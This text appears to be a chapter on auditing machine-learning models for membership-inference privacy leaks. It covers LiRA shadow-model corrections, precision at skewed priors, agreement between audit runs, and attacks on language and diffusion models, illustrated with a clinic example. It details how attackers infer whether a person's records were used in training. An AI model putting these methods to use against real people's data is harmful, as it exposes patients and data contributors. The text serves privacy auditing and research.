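Aerni and colleagues use a deliberately absurd "name and shame" defence to show that an overall rate can hide one person's complete exposure. The defence publishes whether one particular person was in the training set and reveals nothing about anyone else. In a test on 20,000 records, no attack's true-positive rate could exceed its false-positive rate by more than 0.005 percentage points, so the defence would look almost perfectly private. Adding more records to the test would make it look even better, although that person would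 still be fully exposed.

Few auditors can train 20,000 models, or even the few thousand needed to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% for a single record. Aerni and colleagues instead plant canaries that imitate the most exposed records. They gave 500 pictures random wrong labels and put each into the training data of half of 64 models. Attacking each model with the other 63 as shadow models gives 32,000 guesses, 16,000 of them about non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives. The results closely matched those for the single most exposed picture.

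Good canaries must not resemble each other. A model trained on 500 pictures of boats on land can learn that boats can be on land without memorising any one picture. Canaries must also suit the defence being tested, since wrong labels are useless for testing a method that learns mainly from unlabelled pictures. For the clinic, patient records with the outcome reversed would be an obvious choice, but testing them would not identify the real patients most at risk.

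*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines data from real patients. Imperial College London describes it as one of the first patient-level privacy audits of medical AI. Including a patient's record in the training data can substantially change a model's prediction for that patient, and for some patients the change allows nearly perfect attacks, according to the summary in *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026). Nature Asia reports that the risk was higher for people underrepresented in the data, including those with rare diseases, members of racial minorities and people of the less common gender in a dataset. The risk also rose with model size. The researchers want developers to assess each patient's risk before releasing a model, according to the Technical University of Munich (2026).

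Their measure of a patient's exposure needs no more than the four numbers that LiRA already estimates. Jälkö and colleagues give the formula, which is exact if both curves are Gaussian and the attacker uses a simple threshold:

AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²)).

The typical patient in the example has an AUC of 0.68 and the unusual one 0.98. A clinic could use 256 models to calculate the AUC for each of its 40,000 patients and see whether the high values cluster in one group.

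*Memorisation bias in medical AI* finds that training on a patient's past records also shifts the model's predictions for that patient's future records, even when the patient's health has changed. This suggests that the model sometimes relies on features that identify the patient instead of signs of the disease. People who contributed data may then get a wrong diagnosis later, even if no one attacks the model. This gives auditors another reason to keep all of one patient's records on the same side of the split.

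### Shadow sets from a limited pool

Jälkö and colleagues found two faults in the way researchers usually calculate these figures. The more basic one affects the spread of the IN and OUT curves. LiRA should measure how much a patient's φ varies when the rest of the training set is a fresh sample from the population, but in practice every shadow model draws from the same pool. If the pool had 40,000 records and each model trained on 39,999 of them, the models would be nearly identical apart from the randomness of training. The curves would be much too narrow, and even a slight difference between their means would look like clear evidence of membership.

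Sampling theory gives the size of the effect. If each model trains on N records from a pool of N₊, the variance shrinks by the factor

f = 1 − N / N₊.

Both standard deviations shrink by √f, so the fraction inside the AUC formula grows by 1/√f. Suppose a patient's true AUC is 0.69 and the two curves are equally wide. This is what the clinic's auditor would read off, if all the variation came from which records each model trained on:

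| Records per model, out of 40,000 | f | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 35,000 | 0.125 | 0.92 |

Using random halves, the usual design, therefore raises the figure from 0.69 to 0.76. Carlini and colleagues' CINIC-10 test could not have revealed this effect. They found that overlap with the target's data made no difference, but each model trained on roughly a fifth of the available pool with or without overlap, so the variance shrank by about the same amount in both cases.

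The narrower curves are accurate for some attackers, such as an insurer that held the list of 40,000 patients and knew that the model was trained on half of their records. The figure overstates what someone with only a general sample of such patients could learn.

The simple correction divides each variance by f. Measuring a ROC curve also requires rescaling the target models' scores, because the targets come from the same pool. The auditor multiplies each score's distance from the mean of its true group, IN or OUT, by 1/√f. An auditor can do this because they know which records are members, but an attacker without that knowledge can't.

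The simple correction can go too far. Part of the variation comes from random starting parameters and the order of the records, and a limited pool does not reduce that part. Jälkö and colleagues therefore split the variance in two:

σ_obs²(f) = f σ_pop² + σ_rem².

Here σ_pop² is the variation due to the choice of records and σ_rem² is the remainder. The auditor measures the variance with two pool sizes, keeping the number of training records the same, and solves for both terms. Suppose the clinic trains models on 4,000 records each, and a patient's variance is 0.80 with a pool of 8,000 and 1.00 with a pool of 40,000 (invented numbers). Then f is 0.5 for the smaller pool and 0.9 for the larger, so σ_pop² is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50, and σ_rem² is 0.80 − 0.25, or 0.55. The true variance is their sum, 1.05. Dividing 0.80 by 0.5 would give 1.60, which would make the patient look safer than they are.

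To test the corrections, Jälkö and colleagues needed a reference free of the fault. For each of 100 records, they trained models on samples from the whole population dataset, with and without that record. They then repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller pools. On both census data and pathology images, the uncorrected AUC exceeded the reference by more as the pool shrank. The simple correction worked well for the images. On the census data, it tended to understate the risk when models used a large share of the pool, and the split correction generally stayed closer to the reference. The split correction requires training a second set of shadow models, so they advise applying at least the simple version, which needs no extra training.

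### Pooling scores across records

The other fault, noted earlier, is that a pooled false-positive rate can average very different rates for individual records. With LiRA, the rates differ because a non-member's chance of reaching a given ratio, such as 20, depends on how far apart that record's two curves are.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the IN and OUT means are three standard deviations apart for half of the clinic's patients and half a standard deviation apart for the rest. The auditor wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

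| | Far-apart half: FPR | Far-apart half: TPR | Close half: FPR | Close half: TPR | Average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on the ratio | 0.2% | 55% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| 0.1% for every patient | 0.1% | 46% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 23% |

Under the single threshold, all the false alarms involve patients with well-separated curves. The 27% is correct for an insurer that cares only about its total number of false alarms, but it overestimates the average patient's exposure when the attacker is held to the same low false-alarm rate for every patient.

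Jälkö and colleagues' rescaling, which evens out these rates, replaces the ratio with

sign(μ_in − μ_out) × (φ − μ_out) / σ_out,

which is how many standard deviations the target's φ lies from the OUT mean, in the direction that membership would push it. For non-members, this number follows the same standard bell curve whoever the patient is. Offline LiRA already puts all patients on a common scale in this way. The price is some power when the IN and OUT curves have different widths, because a threshold on this number is then no longer the best possible test.

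Jälkö and colleagues trained 4,096 models, calculated each record's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, and used the average of these rates as the reference. Pooled ratios overestimated this average on both the census data and CIFAR-10, while the corrected scores came close to it with as few as 64 models. Also correcting for the limited pool lowered all the estimates but did not change the pattern.

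Carlini and colleagues trained models on random halves of the data and pooled scores across records and ten repeated attacks, so by these standards the 8.4% in their comparison is probably too high. However, all the attacks were tested on the same models, and the 28-fold lead over the attack classifier is far larger than the errors Jälkö and colleagues measured.

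## Precision when members are rare, and agreement between runs

If an insurer attacks the clinic's model and gets a "yes", the precision is the probability that this answer is right. It depends on the model, the attack and the prior, which is the share of members among the people the insurer tests.

Suppose the insurer tests N people, and a share π of them are members. The attack flags N × π × TPR members and N × (1 − π) × FPR non-members. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

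precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR].

This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to use in terms of odds:

odds after a "yes" = odds before × TPR / FPR.

The clinic's stricter test has a true-positive rate of 3% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by 30. At the original threshold the rates are 74% and 50%, and a "yes" multiplies the odds by only 1.48. The precision is then:

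| Share of members among the people tested | Stricter test | Original threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.8% | 59.7% |
| 10% | 76.9% | 14.1% |
| 1% | 23.3% | 1.5% |

The bottom row could represent a city of a million people that includes the clinic's 10,000 members. The stricter test flags 300 members and 990 other people. The original threshold flags 7,400 members and 495,000 others.

These figures assume that the attack wrongly flags city residents as often as it wrongly flagged the left-out patients in the audit, which may not be true of people without the disease. They are also uncertain because the false-positive rate is based on ten false alarms. If the stricter test multiplies the odds of membership by between 16 and 60, its precision at a 10% prior is between 64% and 87%.

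When members are rare, high precision requires a very low false-positive rate. If one person in a hundred is a member, the true-positive rate must be 1,881 times the false-positive rate for a "yes" to be correct 95% of the time. A test that finds 3% of members could then flag at most 0.0016% of non-members, and at that rate an auditor would need over 600,000 non-members to expect even ten false alarms.

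### The case for skewed priors

Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues argue for reporting precision at unequal priors in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. Their version of the membership game picks a member with probability p instead of 1/2. Their example is a hospital that trains a model on its patients during an epidemic, where the non-members are everyone else in the city. With differential privacy at ε = 5, 100 non-members per member and a false-positive rate of 1%, they calculate that the advantage could reach 98 percentage points, although only about half of the flagged people would be members.

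The same reasoning also limits precision. If δ is negligible, the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, so a "yes" multiplies the odds of membership by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, no attack can raise a 1% prior above 2.7%. Even at ε = 4, which permits 98% accuracy on an even split, precision cannot exceed 36% with the same prior.

Jayaraman and colleagues then tested attacks on a model of shoppers' purchases. Their own attack, Merlin, adds slight random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises, because training tends to leave members near a low point of the loss. A second attack, Morgan, also requires the record's loss to lie within a certain range. This excludes the very lowest losses, which many easy non-members share. The table shows the highest precision each attack reached:

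| Non-members per member | Loss threshold | Shokri and colleagues' attack | Merlin | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 73.4% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 62.3% | 84.0% | 99.1% |
| 10 | 21.2% | 33.1% | 69.7% | 97.5% |

A stricter threshold could not make the loss attack precise. About 960 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of zero, so any threshold that flagged any records also flagged nearly 10% of non-members. The Morgan attack stayed precise by flagging very few records. Its advantage on the even split was 0.1 percentage points, which means it found roughly ten of the 10,000 members.

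### LiRA against well-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez re-tested LiRA and argue that earlier tests overstated the attack's success for four reasons: the targets were overconfident about their training records, the thresholds came from the target's own labels, half the tested records were members, and the tests didn't check whether a second run would flag the same records.

Each setting had 256 models, and each model served once as the target, with a threshold taken only from the other 255. Standard training followed the recipe of the original LiRA test. The regularised models used some combination of more varied changes to the training images, a stronger penalty on large parameters, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The pretrained models also used these measures but started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

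In the table, the loss ratio is the average loss on new records divided by the average loss on training records. The share of members found uses thresholds tuned on the target. The precision columns use shadow thresholds chosen to give a false-positive rate of 0.001%.

| Target model | Accuracy on new records | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Precision, 10% prior | Precision, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
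| CIFAR-10, standard | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% | 93.7% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% | 89.5% | 64.6% |
| Traffic signs, standard | 98.7% | 1.4 | 0.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% |
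| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.9% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 32.5% | 26.2% |
| Shopping, standard | 94.9% | 1.7 | 4.5% | 98.8% | 89.9% |
| Shopping, regularised | 93.2% | 1.2 | 0.8% | 81.1% | 57.7% |

On CIFAR-10, better training cut the share of members found by a factor of 20 and made the model more accurate. Rahmani and colleagues saw the same pattern. Of their ten networks, the one trained with every image augmentation was the hardest to attack and the most accurate, at 89.2% compared with 76.6% for the one trained without any.

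Shadow thresholds transferred poorly to the well-trained models. On the regularised CIFAR-10 models, the false-positive rate averaged 0.033%, 33 times the intended 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.466 points across targets. Thresholds tuned on the target gave 100% precision at every prior, but this means little because each target had only about 25,000 non-members. A rate of 0.001% allows only 0.25 false positives among that many, so tuning put the threshold above every non-member.

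The small number of false alarms also makes the precision columns unstable. Against a typical pretrained CIFAR-10 model, the attack flagged about 21 members, and a single false alarm lowers its precision from 100% to under 18% at a 1% prior. The 49.1% in the table is an average of such figures over 256 targets, with a standard deviation of 45 points. Precision calculated from the average true-positive and false-positive rates is about 5% at a 1% prior and 35% at a 10% prior, which is closer to the share of flags that would be correct if someone attacked many such models. Precision is steadier at a looser false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate and a 10% prior, it was 91.9% against the standard CIFAR-10 models, 72.8% against the regularised ones and 37.3% against the pretrained ones.

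Some of the weakness came from the version of LiRA in the table, which estimates a separate spread of scores for each record. A version that shares one spread among all records found 0.64% of the regularised CIFAR-10 models' members, compared with 0.22% for the version in the table, and its false-positive rate stayed at 0.002%. Its precision was 96.7% at a 10% prior and 80.1% at a 1% prior. A sensible attacker would use the shared spread on such models, so regularisation protects them less than the drop in precision that Jebreel and Sánchez report for the main version suggests.

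### The loss ratio as a warning sign

The loss ratio takes very little compute because it needs only two averages and no shadow models. Across 41 configurations, Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA identified more members as the ratio rose, and that models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. The ratio reflects overconfidence that accuracy doesn't show. The standard CIFAR-10 models were only six points more accurate on their training pictures than on new ones, but their loss was 71 times as high on the new pictures.

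The ratio is less reliable for comparing different kinds of data. The standard CIFAR-100 models had a much lower ratio than the standard CIFAR-10 models but leaked more. The standard shopping models, with a ratio of 1.7, leaked more than the regularised CIFAR-10 models, with a ratio of 1.9. A low ratio can also mean that the model has learned too little to be useful, so developers should check the loss as well.

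Because the ratio is based on averages, it can miss a few badly exposed people, such as the 100 patients whom the clinic's model memorised in the earlier example. If the model's average loss were almost zero on them and 0.50 on everyone else, the average training loss would be 0.495 and the ratio 1.01, about the same as for the safest model in the table. A high ratio is a good reason to fix the training before running a full audit, but a low ratio doesn't justify skipping the audit.

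### How many published attacks pass a realistic test

Some of the same researchers went back over the published evidence. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 13 attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They hold that an attack is a serious threat only if it meets five conditions at once:

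1. The data can give something away. The training set must cover a whole population, no two people who look alike to the attacker may differ in the confidential detail, and the attacker must plausibly know what the attack assumes.
2. The target does not overfit, meaning that its accuracy on training and new records differs by at most ten points.
3. The target is good enough to deploy, with accuracy within 5% of the best published result.
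4. The attack has almost no false positives, and at least 95% of the records it flags are members when the prior is 10%.
5. The attack is affordable. It needs at most one extra model, and neither its decision rule nor its number of queries is too costly.

Only 16 of the 61 combinations met the fourth condition. LiRA met it on four of its five datasets. Lowering the prior from 50% to 10% reduced the precision of Shokri and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100 from 97% to 78%. Eight of the 13 attacks, including LiRA, required too much computation, and none met conditions 2 to 5 together.

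The count of 16 may be too low, because the original papers did not report enough to judge reliability for about ten combinations. It may also be too high, since some passes rest on a handful of records. One attack on handwritten digits reached 100% precision by finding a single member, and another found an average of three in CIFAR-100. An attack that gets three guesses out of three right could still have a true precision as low as 37%.

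That no attack met all the conditions reflects how researchers have tested attacks more than what attacks can do. Only seven of the 37 combinations with enough information to check for overfitting had a target that was both competitive and not overfitted. The LiRA re-test is better evidence because it attacked well-trained models directly. It found much less leakage on them, but still some.

The affordability condition compares the attacker's compute with the developer's, but that comparison makes little sense for a small model, because hundreds of shadow models can be trained quickly. If the clinic's model trains in two minutes, 256 shadow models take less than nine hours. Even for CIFAR-10, Jebreel and Sánchez trained that many in 29 hours.

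The main disagreement is over how certain an attacker has to be. Jebreel and colleagues want near-certainty, because a patient can plausibly deny membership if the attacker is less sure. In the clinic's case, the stricter test raises an insurer's estimate for one resident from 1% to 23%. An insurer could ask for a blood test or raise a premium on that basis, even though it would prove nothing in court. Jebreel and Sánchez accept that moderate precision can still provide leads for further investigation.

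### Which records get flagged

One audit may flag a patient's record that the next does not. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of records that both audits flag divided by the number that at least one flags. It is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 if they share no records.

For *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025), Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks repeatedly on the same target, changing only the random seed. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the average index between two runs of the same attack was generally below 0.4, except for the plain loss threshold, which involves no randomness and gives the same list every time. Jebreel and Sánchez cite the 0.4 figure as if it applied at a rate of 0.1%. At that lower rate, most attacks found fewer than ten members consistently across all runs. The disagreement between runs came mainly from the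 random division and ordering of the shadow data, and the shadow models' starting parameters made little difference.

Different attacks also find different members. When Wang and colleagues pooled the members each attack found in any of six runs, the index between two attacks was still mostly below 0.4. When they kept only the members each attack found in all six runs, the index was mostly below 0.1.

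A single attack can therefore miss people whom another would find. To use this, the researchers combined four attacks, each run six times, and flagged a record if most runs of any one attack flagged it. Flagging more records also produces more false alarms, so they compared the combination with single attacks at the same overall false-positive rate of 0.1%:

| Dataset | Best single attack | Four attacks combined |
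|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0% of members | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.2% | 20.8% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The thresholds came from the target's own labels, and LiRA had only 20 shadow models, so the individual attacks were weaker than they could have been. Combining attacks is still useful, since LiRA and Attack R, run on the same shadow models, together found about twice as many members as either did alone.

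Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their whole CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with different seeds, training 256 new models each time, and listed the pictures that LiRA flagged as members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The index of agreement between the lists was about 50% for two runs and 7.6% for all 12. When the runs also differed in settings such as the network's architecture, it fell as low as 2.5%.

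The 7.6% understates the agreement between runs, because the denominator counts every picture that any run flagged and so grows with each run. Each run flagged about 1,550 pictures on average. Two runs had 954 in common, or 62% of an average list, and all twelve had 367 in common, or 24%.

Ranking the pictures by how strongly LiRA's scores separated models trained with and without them gave steadier results. The rankings from two runs had an average correlation of 0.83. On average, 330 of one run's top 500 pictures were also in another run's top 500, and about 90% of the others were still in its top 6%. A clinic that wants to protect its 400 most exposed patients out of 40,000 would therefore do better to protect the top 2,400 in the ranking, or to combine the rankings from several runs.

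Patients are still at risk when the lists are unstable, because a released model has memorised particular people and exposes them even if another training run would have memorised others. If the clinic releases a newly trained version every few months, different patients may be exposed each time. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, twelve runs together flagged 4,833 pictures, about three times as many as an average run.

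### Worst case or realistic attacker

True-positive and false-positive rates are still worth reporting because neither depends on the prior, which varies with the attacker's situation and which the auditor usually can't know. Given both rates, readers can work out the precision for any prior they think plausible. Reporting only the precision at a 1% prior could make a leaky model look harmless.

An attacker may also have information that raises the prior. Suppose the insurer tests only applicants who take a drug for the clinic's disease, and one in three of them is a member. A "yes" on the stricter test is then right 94% of the time, if the error rates are the same for this group. High precision can be misleading when the prior is high. When Jayaraman and colleagues tested the loss threshold on ten members for every non-member, its precision was 96.5%, but calling everyone a member would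 have been right 90.9% of the time.

An audit of the worst case may use membership labels that no outsider has, but how much they help depends on the attack. For the CIFAR-100 baseline in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, LiRA's accuracy was 74.2% with thresholds tuned on the target's labels and 67.5% with thresholds from shadow models. The quantile attack scored 80.5% either way. On a model trained with DP-SGD, LiRA did worse with the labels (50.0%) than without them (54.2%), so accuracy with the labels is not always an upper bound on accuracy without them.

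The different conventions answer different questions:

| Question | Source of the threshold | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| How much could this attack reveal to someone with ideal information? | The target's own labels | TPR at a low FPR |
| How well could an outsider do? | Shadow models only | TPR, and the FPR the attack actually reached |
| How far should an outsider believe a "yes"? | Shadow models only | Precision, with the prior stated |
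| Which patients need protection? | None, because the auditor ranks the records | Rankings from several runs |

On the third question, Jebreel and Sánchez advise trying several plausible priors when the true one is unknown. The clinic's auditor could report the precision for an insurer that screens the whole city, for one that tests only people with suspicious prescriptions, and for one that already suspects a particular person.

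## Auditing language and image models too large to retrain

The clinic's auditor can train 256 shadow models overnight. With a commercial language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues, even one would cost too much. Suppose that one of the clinic's patients has blogged about the treatment and wants to know whether a developer trained such a model on the posts. The protocol now fails at several steps:

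- The patient can't train shadow models, because of the cost and because developers often keep their training methods secret.
- Nobody outside the company has the list of training texts, so there are no known members on which to test an attack.
- There are no left-out records either. Researchers have often used texts written after the developer stopped collecting data, and these differ from the members in more than membership.

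### Non-members chosen by date

Two research groups published test sets of this kind in 2023 and reported attacks that seemed to work well. WikiMIA, the better-known set, uses Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from 2023 onwards as non-members.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) showed how much the dates could matter. They attacked the Pythia models, a public family with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained them on the Pile, a text collection whose makers set aside a random test portion, so the researchers had matched members and non-members. None of their five attacks needs shadow models. The simplest uses the model's loss on a passage, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). The most successful overall subtracts from this the loss of a second, unrelated language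 model, because some passages are easy for any model to predict.

Against the largest model, this comparison attack had an AUC of 0.58 on Wikipedia articles. When Duan and colleagues used articles from August 2023 onwards as the non-members, the AUC rose to 0.80 with the same model and attack.

Das and colleagues then beat the best published attacks on eight test sets without querying any model, using the model-free check described earlier. The table gives the share of members found on four of these sets, at a false-positive rate of 5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others:

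| Members | Non-members | Best published attack | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 (WikiMIA) | Event pages from 2023 onwards | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Old books that Project Gutenberg put online before February 2019 | Books of the same age that it put online later | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Scientific preprints from before March 2023 | Preprints from March 2023 | 5.9% | 10.6% |
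| Preprints from February 2023 only | Preprints from March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The clues that separated members from non-members were often trivial. On WikiMIA, a rule that only looked for the latest date in a passage found 52.3% of the members. Project Gutenberg had changed the web links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html", so the links helped show when a copy was made. A preprint that cites nothing from 2022 or later is almost certainly old, and a rule based on this found 10.6% of the members with no false alarms. Even a one-month gap could leave a clue, because the term "GPT-4" was about 25 times as common in March 2023, when OpenAI released that model, as in February.

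*Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the field at about the same time and found at least ten attack methods that researchers had tested on such data. Meeus had helped build the Gutenberg and preprint sets. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA. It still reached 0.89 on the Gutenberg books after the reviewers cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove the prefaces, partly because recently transcribed books contain fewer racial slurs and old spellings.

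Eleven attacks, old and new, had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54 across six kinds of text when tested on random splits of the Pile against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The newer attacks did no better than the older ones they had supposedly surpassed.

### Why the attacks are weak

Duan and colleagues give two explanations. One is that a large language model usually makes only about one pass over its training data, which is so large that a single pass leaves little trace. In support of this, they attacked models trained for several passes over the same texts and found that attack success rose steadily with the number of passes.

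The other is that test texts overlap with training texts. In the Pile, an average of 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia test text also occur somewhere in the training texts. For computer code from GitHub, the average is 76.9%. Many non-members therefore contain passages that are in the training data. Keeping only the non-members with an overlap of 20% or less raised the AUC of one attack on medical papers from 0.51 to 0.79.

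That rise is poor evidence that overlap had been hiding a leak. Meeus and colleagues applied their word-counting classifier to the same filtered papers and got an AUC of 0.78 without querying a language model. Filtering out the overlapping non-members leaves unusual ones, which are easy to recognise. Duan and colleagues had warned that this filtering makes members and non-members differ, and did not recommend it for benchmarks.

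Overlap also makes it unclear what counts as a member. Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in passages from the training data. At a threshold that flagged 5% of real non-members, the comparison attack flagged at most 0.3% of the altered passages. Suppose another website had copied the patient's post with one typing error, and the developer had collected only the copy. The model would have learned everything in the post, but the attack would probably not flag the original.

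Published results still disagree. Chen, Han and Miyao, in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, suggest that a single test can't represent such a large and varied body of text, and compare the methods over many settings instead. *A Missing Testbed for LLM Pre-Training Membership Inference Attacks* improves the test data by drawing documents of varying length at random from the pre-training data, removing duplicates at several levels of strictness, and using statistical tests to look for remaining differences between members and non-members.

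### Training thousands of language models

None of these attacks uses shadow models, so their failure could mean either that the attacks are weak or that the models reveal little about membership. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The paper later appeared as *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*.

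For each experiment they took a pool of web texts, up to 100 million of them, and trained each model on a random half. They then ran LiRA against a target, using 128 shadow models. Going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. In the main experiment, each model read its texts once, and the amount of text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. The results were:

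| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

Strong attacks therefore work on language models, but not very well. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were members. Half the pool were members, so being on that list multiplies the odds of membership by about 2.5. If only one candidate text in a hundred were a member, being on the list would raise the probability of membership to about 2.4%. The clinic's stricter test would raise it to 23%.

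Membership leakage increased when models trained on the same texts repeatedly. A membership attack on a model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass through the training data, but 0.744 after two passes through half as much text. Texts used late in training were easier to detect than those used early, and longer texts were easier to detect than shorter ones.

These results don't give a safe estimate for larger systems. Hayes and colleagues increased the training data in step with model size and expected roughly the same AUC at every size, but the AUC rose and fell for reasons they could not establish. When they fixed the training set at about 8 million texts, larger models always leaked more. Their largest model was trained on about 20 billion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion, according to the figure Meeus and colleagues cite, which is 750 times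 as many. The low AUCs make it plausible that a much larger model, trained on most of its texts only once, would also be hard to attack on average, but they provide little evidence about texts that appear many times in the data.

Hayes and colleagues also present their results as an upper bound on what attacks that need less compute could achieve in such settings. This is only roughly true, because their version of LiRA reduces each text to one number, its loss, and attacks that use more information per text can find more members.

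### What an auditor can use instead

The cleanest substitute for retraining requires the developer to set aside a random sample of documents before training. This takes almost no extra work and gives the auditor matched non-members. If the developer flips a coin to decide whether to include each document, the split can also be used for a one-run audit of differential privacy. The developers of Pythia, GPT-Neo, OLMo and CroissantLLM have published such splits. Das and colleagues also recommend the models from DataComp and DataComp-LM, two projects that trained models on random samples of much larger web collections. Those projects usually filtered the sample before training, so an auditor must apply the same filter to the non-members.

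Auditors can run a similar test on a snapshot of a model saved during training. Texts that the model trained on before the snapshot are members, and those it trained on only afterwards are non-members. If the developer shuffled the data before training, both groups come from the same distribution.

With a random hold-out, an auditor can estimate an attack's true-positive and false-positive rates for that model, on documents like those in the sample. These rates don't show how well the same attack would work on another company's model. The overlap problem also remains, and an auditor who removes duplicates too aggressively creates a new difference between the groups, as happened with the medical papers.

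Inserted markers avoid the overlap. A developer or a website owner generates random sequences, plants some of them in the training data and keeps the rest out as non-members. Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on such sequences in CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. With sequences of up to 100 tokens, the comparison attack had an AUC of 0.54 when a sequence appeared 10 times, 0.62 at 100 times and 0.70 at 1,000 times. Their word-counting classifier also reached 0.54, so the result for 10 repetitions may not reflect any memorization.

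Markers are stranger than ordinary text and often repeated, so they can support claims about worst-case risk. They are also useful for comparing attacks, since the auditor can vary the number of repetitions. But they overstate the risk to a blog post that appears once. The choice of marker can also favour some attacks over others. The researchers generated their markers with the language model LLaMA 2, which the comparison attack also used as its second model.

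An auditor who can't retrain the target can train smaller shadow models of the same kind, or borrow someone else's model for comparison. Small models show how a training recipe behaves at that size, but the jumps in the Hayes results suggest that extrapolating to larger models is risky. Borrowed models need no training but are unreliable, and most of those Duan and colleagues tried gave poor results. A good comparison model should be trained on similar but separate data, which is hard to find because developers collect text from the same web.

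Fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training an existing model on a smaller, specialised collection, makes the whole protocol practical again. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a public language model on its doctors' letters. Its auditor can group the letters by patient, leave out a random half of the patients, and repeat the fine-tuning on other halves to get shadow models. The results apply only to the letters, not to the data the original developer used. The letters are usually the clinic's main concern, because specialised collections are more likely to contain sensitive information, as Meeus and colleagues note.

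If non-members can only be chosen by date, the dates should be as close to the cutoff as possible. Meeus and colleagues compared preprints from the last month before the OpenLLaMA model's cutoff with preprints from the month after. Their word-counting classifier's AUC fell to 0.53, and attacks on the model performed close to guessing. This method can roughly check kinds of text that are published frequently, but it requires an accurate cutoff date, and the patient can't use it to learn about posts from years earlier.

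### Image generators with known members

Researchers who attack image generators face the same difficulties. *DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) avoided most of them by attacking smaller diffusion models with known training sets. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures and can then create a picture by starting from pure noise.

DIME relies on the fact that the best possible noise-remover in effect computes a weighted average of its training pictures, with the most weight on those nearest the input. If the attacker submits a training picture, almost all the weight falls on that picture, so the average lands on it. Earlier attacks measured how far the average lands from the submitted picture, but this can fail. If the training set consists of the numbers −1 and 1 and the attacker tests 0, the average is exactly 0, although 0 is not in the set. DIME therefore also estimates how widely the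 contributing pictures are spread. Their variance is 1 in this example and would be 0 for an isolated member. The attacker needs at least two queries and must be able to read the noise that the model predicts, so a service that returns only finished pictures would not be exposed.

For four datasets, the researchers used models trained on one part of the data and held out an equal part as non-members. They chose the attack's settings on half of each group and tested them on the other half. The table gives the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1%, with 11 queries for DIME and the best result at any number of queries for the older attacks:

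| Dataset | Members and non-members | Best older attack | DIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 each | 17.0% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 each | 19.0% | 26.9% |
| STL10-U (unlabelled photographs) | 10,000 each | 80.9% | 97.8% |
| CelebA (faces of celebrities) | 30,000 each | 12.9% | 14.1% |

These are reliable measurements of severe leaks, but only for models trained on tens of thousands of images, far fewer than commercial generators use. The researchers also attacked a larger model trained on ImageNet and identified 15.3% of members, but they took the non-members from ImageNetV2, a separate collection built to resemble the original. Some of that success may come from differences between the two collections.

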